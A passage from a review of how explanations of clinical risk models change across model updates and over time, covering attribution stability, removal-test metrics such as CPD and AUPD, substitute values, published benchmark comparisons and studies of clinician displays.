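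The penalty brought predictions closer to the median on all three datasets. On GUSTO-I, for example, the distance fell from 5.9 to 1.9 points. However, the penalty acts on predictions, and Matijevic and Yau did not train a second stable network to check whether its attributions would match those of the first. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that stabilizes predicted risks will also stabilize the explanations for them.

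Results from outside medicine are similar. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one case, two models had nearly identical accuracy, but a feature that ranked first in one ranked eleventh of 20 in the other. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions but disagree on attributions, and traces this disagreement to the hypothesis class, the family of functions that a type of model can represent. A hospital that replaces a neural network with decision trees should therefore expect its explanations to change even if the predicted risks barely change.

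Small differences can also build up over many updates. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained a model 50 times on artificial data with strongly correlated features, adding 5% noise each time. The correlation between the original feature ranking and the current one fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then partly recovered to 0.42 by round 50. Real updates may be less noisy, but clinical inputs are often as strongly correlated as these features.

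Developers have some control over how much retraining changes a model's explanations. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) retrained neural networks on slightly altered data. Explanations changed more when the original network had trained for longer, and smaller training batches made the retrained network less likely to end up with parameters similar to the original's.

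### Separating the patient from the model

Suppose a hospital installs a new version overnight and a patient's displayed risk rises from 20% to 40%. Running each version on each day's data gives four predictions:

| | Yesterday's data | Today's data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 28% |
| New model | 26% | 40% |

The display showed only the 20% and the 40%. The other two predictions make it possible to divide the 20-point rise between the patient and the model, but the answer depends on which one changes first:

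| Order | Credit to the patient | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data first (20%, 28%, 40%) | 8 points | 12 points |
| Model first (20%, 26%, 40%) | 14 points | 6 points |
| Average | 11 points | 9 points |

The average is the Shapley value with the patient and the model as the two players. It gives each of them half of the 6 points that appear only when both change, for instance because the new model responds more strongly to the fever that began this morning.

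The average is a fair default for an audit, but one of the two orders often suits a doctor better. A doctor who has used the old model for a year knows how to interpret its predictions, so it helps to show them the 28% that the old model would have predicted today. For a graph of the patient's risk over the week, recalculating the earlier points with the new model makes more sense. The line then rises from 26% to 40% only because the patient's data changed.

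Each share can be divided further among the inputs. For the patient's share, the methods for explaining a prediction change apply within one version. For the model's share, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old version's attributions from the new version's for the same record. They then check how closely the differences match the change in output. For today's data, the subtraction might look like this:

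| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (baseline) | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| Lactate | +6 | +14 | +8 |
| Blood pressure | +8 | +9 | +1 |
| Breathing rate | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 28% | 40% | +12 |

As in the liver patient's forecasts, the baseline needs its own line, here because the new model gives the average patient a higher risk.

Hemmat and Fatemi found that some updates were harmless. For instance, changing how a nearest-neighbour model searches its stored examples left the ten top-ranked features the same. The largest shift in attributions came from using deeper trees on a breast cancer dataset. A hospital could use this kind of check to decide which updates to examine more closely.

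### What the hospital has to keep

None of this is possible if the hospital overwrites the old model. To recalculate all four predictions, it needs:

- the patient's raw record as it stood at both times, including when each result arrived, because laboratories correct results and staff enter some data late
- both sets of parameters, including any recalibration
- both sets of data-processing rules, down to unit conversions and the averages that fill gaps
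- the baseline for each version, including the exact sample of patients behind a SHAP calculation
- the two risks that staff saw, to confirm that the stored versions reproduce them

Storing only the processed inputs isn't enough, because the new version may process the same raw record differently. The background sample used to set the baseline also affects the explanation. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which used MIMIC-III, SHAP values fluctuated between background samples. For systolic blood pressure, the total variance was 271 with samples of 100 and 24 with samples of 1,000. If a hospital draws a new small sample with each version, some of the apparent change in reasons will come from the new sample.

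Sometimes one of the four predictions can't be computed. The new model may need a test that nobody ordered yesterday, or a supplier may withdraw the old version on the day of the update. Running both versions side by side for a few weeks before and after the switch would at least cover patients in hospital during that time.

### Which features matter more or less

The four predictions explain one patient's change. The people who approve an update also need to know how the model has changed for patients in general. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, use permutation feature importance, which measures how much worse a model's predictions become when a program shuffles one feature's values among the patients:

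$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|h(\tilde{x}_i)-y_i|-|h(x_i)-y_i|\Big),\qquad \Delta\phi_j=\phi_j^{\text{new}}-\phi_j^{\text{old}}$$

Here h is the model, y<sub>i</sub> is patient i's outcome, and x̃<sub>i</sub> is that patient's record with the value of feature j taken from another patient. A positive Δφ<sub>j</sub> means the model relies more on the feature after the update.

Muschalik and colleagues designed the method for models that keep learning from a stream of data. When a detector finds a significant change in accuracy, the program collects a fixed number of new cases. It explains the change only if the average difference between the old and new models' outputs, called the expected discrepancy, exceeds a limit. This second check filtered out false alarms in their tests.

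In the simpler test, the model had to classify objects by size, colour and shape. At first, the right answer was "yes" for small red objects. After 1,250 of 2,000 examples, it became "yes" for medium and large ones. Over 100 runs with each of three types of model, the importance of size rose from about 0.15 to 0.44, colour fell from 0.15 to zero, and shape stayed at zero. These figures are almost exactly what the two rules imply, but they don't show the most important change, that the effect of size had reversed. Similarly, if an old sepsis model predicted higher risk for high temperatures and a new one predicted it for low temperatures, the change in the importance of temperature might be close to zero.

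A harder test used artificial loan applications with nine features. The approval rule depended first on age and salary, then on age and education. For a random forest, the importance of salary fell from 0.26 to 0.03 and that of education rose from 0.01 to 0.32, as they should. But the importance of age rose from 0.17 to 0.30, although its role in the rule did not change. The importance of commission fell from 0.10 to 0.02 even though neither rule used it, because commission depended on salary and the old model had used it as a partial substitute. Muschalik and colleagues advise caution with correlated features and inaccurate models, and acknowledge that they tested only synthetic data.

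A hospital would need to change two parts of the design. The detector reacts to a change in accuracy, so it could miss an update that changes the reasons for predictions but not their accuracy. A hospital that installs versions on known dates can instead run the comparison each time. The method also calculates the old version's feature importance on old cases and the new version's on new cases, which mixes changes in the patients with changes in the model. Running both versions on the same patients avoids this, as it does for a single patient.

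### Which patients get a different answer

A list of features doesn't show which patients an update affects. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which looks for groups of cases where two model versions disagree. It runs both versions on their combined training data and marks each case as "same answer" or "different answer". It then trains a decision tree to predict the mark and turns each branch that leads to "different answer" into a rule. For a sepsis model, a rule might be "age over 80 and lactate between 2 and 3".

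Rida and colleagues tested it on electricity prices, forest types and the same kind of artificial loan data. They trained one random forest on the first part of each dataset and a second forest on everything, after altering the later part in one of three ways. These are the results for electricity prices when each rule had to cover at least 1% of cases:

| Alteration | Flagged cases with a real disagreement | Disagreements found | Average number of rules |
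|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 52% | 25% | 2 |
| Shuffled values | 57% | 51% | 30 |
| Large fixed shift | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

The method works well when an update changes the answer for a compact group of cases and poorly when the changes are small or scattered. Its overall accuracy on the noisy data was 95%, but only because the two forests rarely disagreed. When smaller groups were allowed, the method found 39% of the disagreements caused by noise instead of 25%, but it needed an average of 61 rules, more than most people would read.

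Routine retraining on another year of similar patients probably resembles the noisy case more than the large shift, so a short or empty list of rules is weak evidence that an update is harmless.

DeltaXplainer also needs yes-or-no predictions, so a risk model must have an alert threshold. With a 30% threshold, the two model versions disagree about a patient whose predicted risk rises from 28% to 40%, but not about one whose risk rises from 31% to 80%. A tree that predicts the difference in risk would capture both changes, though Rida and colleagues did not test one.

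### Why comparing two explanations is not enough

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation of an update should start from the change in behaviour and connect it to what the developers did. This position paper on large language models calls the approach XAI<sub>Δ</sub>. It objects that an explanation of the new model alone can't show which of the model's reasons are new. Comparing explanations of the old and new models shows what differs, but not whether the difference caused the new behaviour, or whether any retraining would have produced it.

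They illustrate this with a language model they deliberately retrained on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the original model recommended immediate care in 29% of cases. The retrained model did so less often, by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval). As a control, they trained a "placebo" model in the same way on correct advice, and its rate did not change significantly.

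For one prompt, integrated gradients applied to the retrained model gave the most weight to the word "headache". Subtracting the original model's attributions showed that the word "mild" had gained the most weight. This comparison was more informative, but Ciaperoni and colleagues call it correlational. They then copied the original model's internal values into one late layer of the retrained model while it wrote its answers. The rate of urgent advice rose by 11.8 points, whereas doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect. This is evidence that the late layer helped cause the change, which comparing attributions could not provide.

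The paper turns these steps into ten requirements. Most of them have a counterpart for a clinical risk model, given here in the right-hand column:

| Requirement | Possible clinical version |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Run both versions on the same patients with comparable baselines |
| Localization | Name the inputs, processing rules or parts of the network that changed |
| Contrastive relevance | Play down differences that also occur where the risk stayed the same |
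| Robustness | Repeat the analysis with other patients and random seeds |
| Specificity | Compare the update with a placebo update |
| Causal verifiability | Undo the suspected change and see whether the old risk returns |
| Operability | Identify something the developers can correct |
| Onset localization | Find the intermediate version where the change first appeared |
| Traceability | Keep the data, settings and versions behind each claim |
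| Clarity and calibrated claims | Separate experimental findings from correlations |

The placebo is the most useful idea to apply here, because the bootstrap networks show how much attributions can change without any new information. For a risk model, a placebo update could be retraining on another random draw of the old records. If blood pressure also drops from first place to last in many of those models, we can learn little about the new data from the drop after the real update.

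Undoing a change is often easier in a risk model than in a language model. In the earlier subtraction, lactate accounted for 8 of the 12 points that separated the versions. Those 8 points could come from the new parameters or from the new rule that reads the highest lactate of the past 24 hours. To find out, the developers can run the new parameters with the old rule. If the risk drops from 40% to 33%, the rule accounts for 7 points, and the developers know to discuss it with the clinicians. This result is somewhat uncertain because the new parameters were never fitted to inputs processed with the old rule.

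Copying internal values between layers works only on neural networks whose internals the hospital can access. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that without this access, the change can be located less precisely and causal claims must be narrower. A placebo update also depends on the supplier, because a hospital that buys a closed model can't retrain it. The bad-advice experiment is an easy case because the change was large and planned. Finding the cause of a 3-point shift after routine retraining would be harder, and the paper doesn't attempt it.

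### Do users need more than the current model's reasons?

One could object that a good snapshot explanation from the new version is enough, because the old version no longer affects anybody and an account of how it differed gives doctors one more thing to read.

Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that a snapshot can't identify what the update changed, since any reason it lists may have been there before. This is true, but it matters only if clinicians need to know what changed. Hatherley gives a better reason to think they do. People learn when to rely on a model through repeated use, and an update can make that experience misleading. He cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and software dropped sharply after an update and recovered once users had adjusted. A doctor who has learned that the sepsis model gives too much weight to lactate after surgery may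 keep discounting its alerts after the developers have fixed the problem.

Users may not notice that they need to adjust to an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In these studies, changed explanations also affected how accurate and consistent people thought the system was. Neither Hatherley's argument nor that paper is based on a trial with clinicians, so the size of the effect on a ward is unknown.

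The need also differs between people. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, describe the same problem at the European Central Bank, where retraining can produce contradictory explanations for the same case. They want subject experts, engineers and sometimes managers to be able to detect this, because inconsistent reasons may be a sign of unfair decisions. In a hospital, the developers and whoever approves updates need the full comparison every time, whatever the law requires.

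For clinicians, the objection is partly right. A doctor who joins the ward a year after the update and meets a new patient has no use for the old version. But the old version is useful when a patient's prediction rises from 20% to 40% overnight, because 9 of those 20 points, on the average split, are no reason to think the patient got worse.

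## Testing whether an explanation over time is right

An explanation of a rise in predicted risk is useful only if it matches what the model computed, whether the rise came from the patient's data or from a new model version. Staff can't check this at the bedside, so researchers experiment on the model, usually by removing inputs and measuring how much the output changes. The results and the published rankings of explanation methods depend heavily on how researchers set up these experiments.

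### The removal test

A removal test works like this:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Replace the top-ranked input with a substitute value, run the model again and record how far the output moves.
3. Replace the second input as well, then the third, and continue until K inputs are gone.
4. Go back to the original record and repeat the process from the bottom of the ranking.

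If the explanation is faithful, the output should move a lot in the first run and very little in the second. Jang and colleagues turned the two runs into two scores, cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and cumulative prediction preservation (CPP):

$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big|f(X^{\uparrow}_k)-f(X^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\big|,\qquad \mathrm{CPP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big|f(X^{\downarrow}_k)-f(X^{\downarrow}_{k+1})\big|$$

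Here X<sup>↑</sup><sub>k</sub> is the record without its k highest-ranked inputs, and X<sup>↓</sup><sub>k</sub> is the record without its k lowest-ranked inputs. A good explanation has a high CPD and a low CPP. When the explanation being tested is of a prediction change, the wrapper g replaces the model f.

Earlier tests often removed the K top-ranked inputs together, which lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 40%. Lactate adds 15 percentage points, a normal blood pressure subtracts 15, temperature adds 3 and pulse adds 2. One explanation correctly ranks lactate and blood pressure first, and another ranks temperature and pulse first. Removing lactate and blood pressure together leaves the risk at 40%, while removing temperature and pulse lowers it to 35%, so a test that rewards larger changes would favor the wrong explanation.

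| Top two inputs | Risk after removing one, then both | Movement if removed together | Movement if removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure | 25%, then 40% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Temperature, pulse | 37%, then 35% | 5 points | 5 points |

Removing the inputs together makes the worse explanation look better. Jang and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicts death from MIMIC-III records. They ranked one set of integrated gradients attributions in two ways, first ignoring signs and then putting the positive attributions first. Removing the top 10% of readings together left 97.4% of the predicted outcomes unchanged with the first ranking and 85.5% with the second, so the second looked better. When they removed 50 readings one at a time, the first ranking did better, with a CPD of 0.342 against 0.248.

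The new scores can also be gamed. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could raise its CPD by alternating positive and negative inputs. This probably works because removing an input changes many models' predictions less when the predicted risk is near 0% or 100%, and alternating keeps the risk away from those extremes.

CPD also does not depend on the order of the inputs within the top K. If three removals move the output by 10, 5 and 0 points, CPD is 15 in either that order or the reverse. The area versions, AUPD and AUPP, average the running total after each removal. The running totals are 10, 15 and 15 in the first order, which average 13.3, and 0, 5 and 15 in the reverse order, which average 6.7. AUPD is therefore higher when the most influential input comes first.

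This is the formula in the DeltaSHAP paper. The SWING paper uses the same name for a slightly different calculation, which would give 10.8 and 4.2 here. The difference is small after 50 removals, but after a single removal the SWING formula gives half the score of the DeltaSHAP formula.

None of these scores depends on whether the signs of the attributions are right. A method that reversed every sign would score the same, although its explanations would mislead doctors about which inputs raised the model's output and which lowered it. Checking the signs requires a separate test, in which removing an input with a positive attribution should usually lower the output.

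### The substitute value decides the result

Kim and colleagues ran a removal test on SWING's explanations of a MIMIC-III model, using three substitutes for the removed values. The out-of-distribution score measures how far the altered records are from the distribution of a generative model of patient data.

| Substitute | CPD (thousandths) | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
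| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward-filling | 12.98 | 0.093 |

More than half of the movement measured with zeros disappeared with forward-filling. Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros exaggerate the effect of removing an input because they create unrealistic records, and they use forward-filling in their other tests. (Their main results give SWING a CPD of 23.87 with forward-filling on the same dataset and type of model, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain.)

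A low out-of-distribution score does not show that a substitute is good. Leaving the record unchanged would give the lowest score but test nothing. Forward-filling a steady measurement leaves the record almost unchanged, even if the measurement is a high heart rate that keeps the risk at 80%. Forward-filling is therefore better for testing explanations of a change than for testing explanations of a snapshot.

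The earlier lactate example, in which the risk fell by 14 points, shows how much the substitute matters. The table shows how much that fall changes when a program removes one reading at a time, assuming the excess was also 3 in the hour before the series began.

| Reading | Lactate excess | Movement with zeros | Movement with forward-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 3 | 6 points | 0 points |
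| Hour 2 | 1 | 3 points | 6 points |
| Hour 3 | 1 | 5 points | 0 points |
| Hour 4 | 0 | 0 points | 10 points |

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks hour 1 first and hour 4 last. This ranking is perfect when the test replaces removed readings with zeros. When the test forward-fills them instead, removing the top-ranked reading has no effect and removing the bottom-ranked reading has the largest effect. The explanation is correct for its zero baseline, but the forward-filling test uses a different baseline.

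This mismatch may explain an odd result in the SWING paper. For all 14 existing methods, removing the 50 lowest-ranked cells changed the output more than removing the 50 highest-ranked cells. For integrated gradients, the changes were 33.55 and 13.42. Only SWING showed the expected order, with 17.76 for the lowest-ranked cells and 23.87 for the highest-ranked. SWING's baseline is the patient's own previous window, which resembles forward-filling, so part of its lead may come from using nearly the same substitute values as the test.

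DeltaSHAP's score depends on whether it fills in withheld readings the same way the test does. When Kim and colleagues tried a version that replaced them with zeros, while the test still used forward-filling, its AUPD fell from 22.58 to 8.49, well below the 13.46 that integrated gradients scored.

### Published scores

On MIMIC-III, DeltaSHAP has the highest AUPD (in ten-thousandths), at 22.59. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through a network, is second at 13.95. Kim and colleagues report this 62% improvement in their abstract. On PhysioNet 2019, DeltaSHAP leads by only 13%, with 3.68 against 3.27 for augmented feature occlusion, which substitutes values from the training data.

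DeltaSHAP did not lead on every measure. On MIMIC-III, FIT scored 408 and DeltaSHAP 395 on a measure of how much worse the model becomes at ranking patients by risk after losing the inputs that the explanation ranked highest. Jang and colleagues argue that such measures depend on what happened to the patients, so they test the data as well as the explanation. If a model relies on a misleading input, removing it can make the predictions more accurate, even though the explanation was right to rank it first.

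On MIMIC-III, SWING scored better than WinIT on AUPD, with 16.23 thousandths against 12.25. WinIT scored better on the "macro" version of CPD, with 24.87 against SWING's 22.27. This version averages each reading's attributions over many predictions, including later ones, before ranking the readings. That may favor WinIT, which also adds up a reading's effects on several predictions. On the macro version of CPP, where lower is better, SWING scored 18.20, worse than FIT with 12.07 and ordinary feature occlusion with 16.92.

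WinIT does worse than integrated gradients in the DeltaSHAP paper and better in the main results of the SWING paper. The order also varies within the SWING paper. Scores in this table are comparable only within a row:

| Test | WinIT, AUPD | Integrated gradients, AUPD |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP paper, MIMIC-III | 10.06 | 13.46 |
| DeltaSHAP paper, PhysioNet 2019 | 1.27 | 2.28 |
| SWING paper, MIMIC-III, recurrent network | 12.25 | 9.10 |
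| SWING paper, MIMIC-III, convolutional network | 13.35 | 16.83 |
| SWING paper, PhysioNet 2019, recurrent network | 1.10 | 1.54 |

The order of the two methods therefore depends on the dataset and the type of network as well as on the test. The two papers also test different things:

| | DeltaSHAP paper | SWING paper |
|---|---|---|
| Output tested | The current prediction | The change between two predictions |
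| Inputs the program can remove | Readings from the newest hour | Any cell in the two windows |
| Number removed from the top | 25% of the features measured in that hour, rounded up | 50 cells |

If staff recorded seven vital signs in the newest hour, the DeltaSHAP test removes only two of them. If a method ranks an old, copied lactate value first, one of those two removals has no effect, because forward-filling puts the same value back. DeltaSHAP avoids this problem because it never ranks copied values.

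The averages also hide the cases that matter most on a ward. The published figures imply that the risk changed by 10 points or more in only about 0.7% of the SWING paper's test cases. SWING still had the highest AUPD in that group (312, against 245 for WinIT and 223 for integrated gradients). Over a gap of 24 hours, however, its AUPD was 26.46, below TIMING's 32.38 and about the same as that of integrated gradients. Its CPP was still the best, at 60.29 against 97.93 for TIMING. A hospital that wants to explain changes since yesterday's ward round would therefore choose a different method depending on which measure it used.

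Removal scores can improve when a method loses a useful property. SWING averages over two starting windows, which makes its attributions complete. When Kim and colleagues tested a version without this averaging over the same 24-hour gap, its CPD improved from 41.07 to 55.01, but its CPP got worse.

Neither paper's main results include a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the weaker methods are. The margins of error in the DeltaSHAP paper are also too narrow for comparing methods, because they don't reflect how scores would vary with other patients. For example, the margin for integrated gradients is 0.00 because the method gives the same answer every time on the same patients.

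Each team designed the test that its own method won. Two researchers, Changhun Kim and Eunho Yang, are authors of all three papers, including the one that introduced CPD and CPP. The results may still be right, but a test will favour a method that shares its assumptions, such as forward-filling.

In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared 12 existing methods on six datasets without proposing one of their own. No method was best on every measure. In one test, they started from a record of zeros and restored the readings in order of importance until 90% of the predictions matched the originals. On heartbeat recordings, feature ablation (removing one input at a time) needed 6% of the data and integrated gradients needed 11%. On hand gestures, feature ablation needed 26% and integrated gradients needed 12%. The study predates DeltaSHAP and SWING, and it replaced removed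 readings only with zeros.

### Tests with planted answers

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that an explanation can score well on indirect measures and still be wrong. He also notes that few datasets include the expected explanations. Researchers partly make up for this by generating artificial data with a known answer.

The SWING paper uses two such datasets, each with three series of measurements:

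- **Delayed Spike:** the outcome turns positive exactly two steps after a spike in the first series. A good explanation should point to the spike, not to the readings at the moment when the outcome changes.
- **Switch-Feature:** a hidden state determines which of the three series influences the outcome. At each step the state has a 95% chance of staying the same. A good explanation should move to another series when the state changes.

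Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 series for the first test and 600 for the second, and explained five predictions from each. They did not report how often a method found the planted answer. They reported removal scores instead, again in thousandths:

| Method | Delayed Spike: CPD | Delayed Spike: AUPD | Delayed Spike: CPP | Switch-Feature: CPD | Switch-Feature: CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 318 | 252 | 3 | 536 | 7 |
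| WinIT | 427 | 115 | 398 | 508 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 290 | 251 | 11 | 525 | 9 |
| Augmented occlusion | 257 | 189 | 8 | 534 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 291 | 247 | 13 | 464 | 11 |

WinIT has the highest CPD on Delayed Spike, but removing its lowest-ranked cells changes the output almost as much as removing its highest-ranked ones. The two windows contain only 123 cells, so removing 50 takes out 41% of the data, and even a poor ranking will often include the spike. WinIT's low AUPD suggests that the cells with the most effect came late in its ranking. On Switch-Feature, SWING's lead over augmented occlusion is smaller than the margin of error.

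A more direct score would be the share of cases in which the spike ranks first. Even this score can penalize a faithful explanation, because a trained model may not rely on the planted signal, as Jang and colleagues point out. For example, a network might have learned to respond one step after the spike instead of two, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the planted answer. Testers can check whether the model relies on the spike by deleting it and seeing whether the output falls back.

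Researchers can also write the model by hand, like the lactate model, instead of training it. The right explanation is then certain for a given baseline, but a method that works on a simple formula may still fail on a large network, so it is worth testing on both hand-written and trained models.

### Failures in a critical-care model

Yadav and Subbian looked for failures in a realistic setting, using HiRID, an intensive-care dataset, with 23,643 stays for training and 5,069 for testing. Their model predicts circulatory failure from 231 features, with a 12-hour horizon. A week of data for one patient fills 465,696 cells. The model was accurate, with an area under the curve of 97%, so poor predictions are unlikely to explain most of what they found.

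Besides the sharp changes between neighbouring predictions described earlier, they saw other problems. FIT's attributions jumped from one step to the next. Temporal integrated gradients concentrated on one or two features and gave them nearly the same importance at every step, so the map didn't show what had triggered the failure. RETAIN gave almost every feature high importance, but only after the failure had begun.

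Occlusion, ablation and permutation methods also assigned nonzero attributions to readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian's model could use only past and present readings. Changing a later reading therefore cannot alter an earlier prediction, and its attribution should be exactly zero. Any other value points to a fault in the explanation software or in the way it combines results. This check is useful because it gives a clear answer whatever substitute for the reading the tester chooses.

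The rest of the evidence is weaker. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye for two patients, chosen because they had a complete week of data and more than one period of circulatory failure. They did not measure how much the maps flickered. They also did not report the predicted risks at the moments they compared, so the risk itself may have changed between them. Those moments fell during circulatory failure, but the prediction task covers only patients who are not already in it, so the model's output may mean little then.

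The learned masks that Yadav and Subbian prefer also showed rising importance before the failure. But Dynamask is designed to favor smooth masks, so a smooth map is not evidence that the model's response is smooth. In the SWING paper's MIMIC-III test, Dynamask had the worst CPP of all 15 methods, at 53.07, while Extrmask had the third best, at 29.91. That test used a different model and different data, so it doesn't refute Yadav and Subbian, but it shows that a smooth explanation can poorly reflect what the model uses.

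### Flicker or a faithful change?

An explanation flickers if it changes when the model's use of the inputs has not. A faithful explanation can also change quickly, for instance when oxygen saturation suddenly drops, and this can look the same as flicker on a screen.

To check for flicker, a tester can run the explanation several times on the same window with different random seeds. The data and model stay the same, so any differences are noise. The tester can then alter the readings by less than their measurement error, such as by changing the heart rate by one beat per minute. If the risk stays at 40% but lactate's attribution falls from +12 to +3, the explanation is too unstable to show to staff, whether the method or the model causes the change.

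To check whether a change is faithful, the tester can remove the same input at both times and see whether its effect on the output changed too. Suppose the results for lactate look like this:

| Attribution at 14:00 and 15:00 | Effect of removing lactate at 14:00 and 15:00 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +10, then +5 | 10 points, then 5 points | Faithful change |
| +10, then +5 | 10 points, then 10 points | Flicker |
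| +10, then +10 | 10 points, then 5 points | Too much smoothing |

The third row shows why a hospital should not choose a display just because it is the steadiest. The substitute has to match the method's baseline. The numbers won't agree exactly when inputs have joint effects, so the tester should look for changes in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

It also helps to compare readings by their age as well as clock time, because a model may give older readings less weight. If an apparent change disappears when the tester lines up the readings by age, it came from the moving window, not the patient.

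### A faithful attribution is not a cause

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead a doctor about treatment. For example, patients given norepinephrine, the drug for shock mentioned earlier, have a high risk of death even though the drug lowers that risk.

Suppose 40% of patients on norepinephrine die, compared with 5% of other patients, and 60% of the treated group would have died without the drug. A model trained on these records might add 35 percentage points to the predicted risk for norepinephrine. Deleting the drug from a patient's record would then lower the predicted risk from 40% to 5%, so an attribution of +35 would score well on a removal test, even though stopping the drug in the real patient would raise the risk to 60%.

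Normal measurements can mislead in the same way. A tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml is normal for many adults, but it can still lead a model to predict a high risk, because staff mostly record tidal volume for patients on a ventilator, who are sicker than average. The attribution correctly describes the model, but a doctor who responded by trying to change the tidal volume would be trying to correct a value that is already normal.

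Changing the baseline can help detect this. If 500 ml raises the predicted risk compared with all patients but not compared with other ventilated patients, the model is probably using it as a sign of ventilation. For drugs, a similar comparison among equally ill patients may help, but hospital records rarely capture everything that led a doctor to prescribe. Finding out what a treatment does takes a clinical trial or a study designed to estimate causal effects.

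### A test protocol

A hospital or supplier could test an explanation method in this order:

1. **Fix the question.** Decide whether the display explains a current risk or a change, and since when. Choose the test's substitute to match that question before looking at any scores. When comparing methods, give them the same baseline where possible and report results for at least two substitutes.
2. **Use a known answer.** Run the installed software on a hand-written model and on artificial data with a delayed signal. If the method fails on the hand-written model, find the fault before going on.
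3. **Check the zeros and totals.** Readings from after the prediction, and any column that the model ignores, should get no credit. If the method claims completeness, its attributions should add up to the number on the screen.
4. **Run the removal test on the hospital's own records.** Remove inputs one at a time from the top and the bottom of the ranking, and report CPD, CPP and their area versions. Include a random ranking for comparison. Report large changes in risk separately, and calculate the margins of error by resampling patients.
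5. **Check the signs.** Count how often removing an input with a positive attribution lowers the output, and how often removing one with a negative attribution raises it.
6. **Check for flicker.** Repeat explanations with new seeds and tiny changes to the readings. For the largest shifts between neighbouring predictions, remove the input at both times.
7. **Look for confounded inputs.** Ask clinicians to review the inputs that most often rank first and mark the treatments, and the measurements that staff take mainly in very ill patients.

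A method that does no better than the random ranking in step 4, or often gets the signs wrong in step 5, should not be used on the ward. If several methods pass and their margins of error overlap, the hospital can choose the one that is fastest or easiest to maintain. The developers should reconsider whether the model should use the inputs marked in step 7. A method should not be rejected for reporting these inputs, since a faithful explanation has to include them if the model uses them.

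## Showing changing explanations to clinicians

An explanation that passes every faithfulness test is still useless on a ward if nobody has time to read it. A 48-hour table can produce more than a thousand attributions, but a nurse between two tasks can take in perhaps five, so someone has to choose which five to show and how to draw them.

Researchers judge displays of changing explanations by whether clinicians like them, understand the model better after seeing them, or make better decisions with them. Whether clinicians like a display is the easiest to measure, but it is weak evidence that the display improves their understanding or decisions.

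### Three displays of intubation risk

In 2026, researchers compared three displays for a model that estimates whether an intensive-care patient will need intubation (a breathing tube and a ventilator) within the next hour. The model uses the previous six hours of ten measurements that clinicians selected. The researchers reduced frequent readings to hourly medians and filled gaps with the last value or the population average. They used records of 4,608 adults from MIMIC-III, with two who did not need intubation for every one who did. Of the seven model types they tried, a random forest ranked patients best, with an area under the curve of 0.94, slightly ahead of the neural networks.

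In the SHAP attributions, the most influential input across all patients was the current share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, followed by heart rate and by earlier values of oxygen share and breathing rate. Staff set the oxygen share, so it partly reflects their own worry, as a test order does. The baseline also needs careful interpretation. A third of the patients were intubated, so the average prediction would be about 33%, far above the chance that a typical patient needs a tube in the next hour.

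The researchers drew these attributions in three ways. A force plot, which they adapted to include time, shows how each input raises or lowers the risk from the baseline. A temporal bar chart shows the importance of the inputs over time. A "dual-encoded" heatmap combines the measured values and their attributions, so a clinician can see a fast breathing rate and its effect on the risk together.

The researchers recruited clinicians through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 206 of 217 responses after quality checks. The clinicians answered seven multiple-choice comprehension questions and rated the displays' usefulness, ease of use and their own intention to use them.

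| | Heatmap | Force plot | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred display | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Correct answers | 76% | 92% | 90% |

The heatmap also received the highest ratings on all three scales, each with a mean close to 3.8. It won the vote by 25 percentage points, yet clinicians misread it about three times as often as the force plot. The researchers attributed its popularity to the combined view, which saves readers from matching two separate sources. They note that clinicians saw the displays only briefly, and practice might close the gap, but clinicians on a ward also look at many displays only briefly.

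The comprehension scores are rough. Average accuracy was 78%, but it would have been 86% if the questions had been split evenly among the three displays, so the scores for the force plot and bar chart may each be based on as few as one question. Each display also explains only a single prediction, showing which hours mattered to it but not why the risk differs from an hour earlier.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

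A display can also use counterfactuals or rules instead of attributions. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared all three for a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The attributions were calculated with integrated gradients. The counterfactual explanation showed which measurements would have to follow a different course for the patient to leave the top 5% of risk. The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient there, such as lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and a heart rate above 92 at 25.8 hours.

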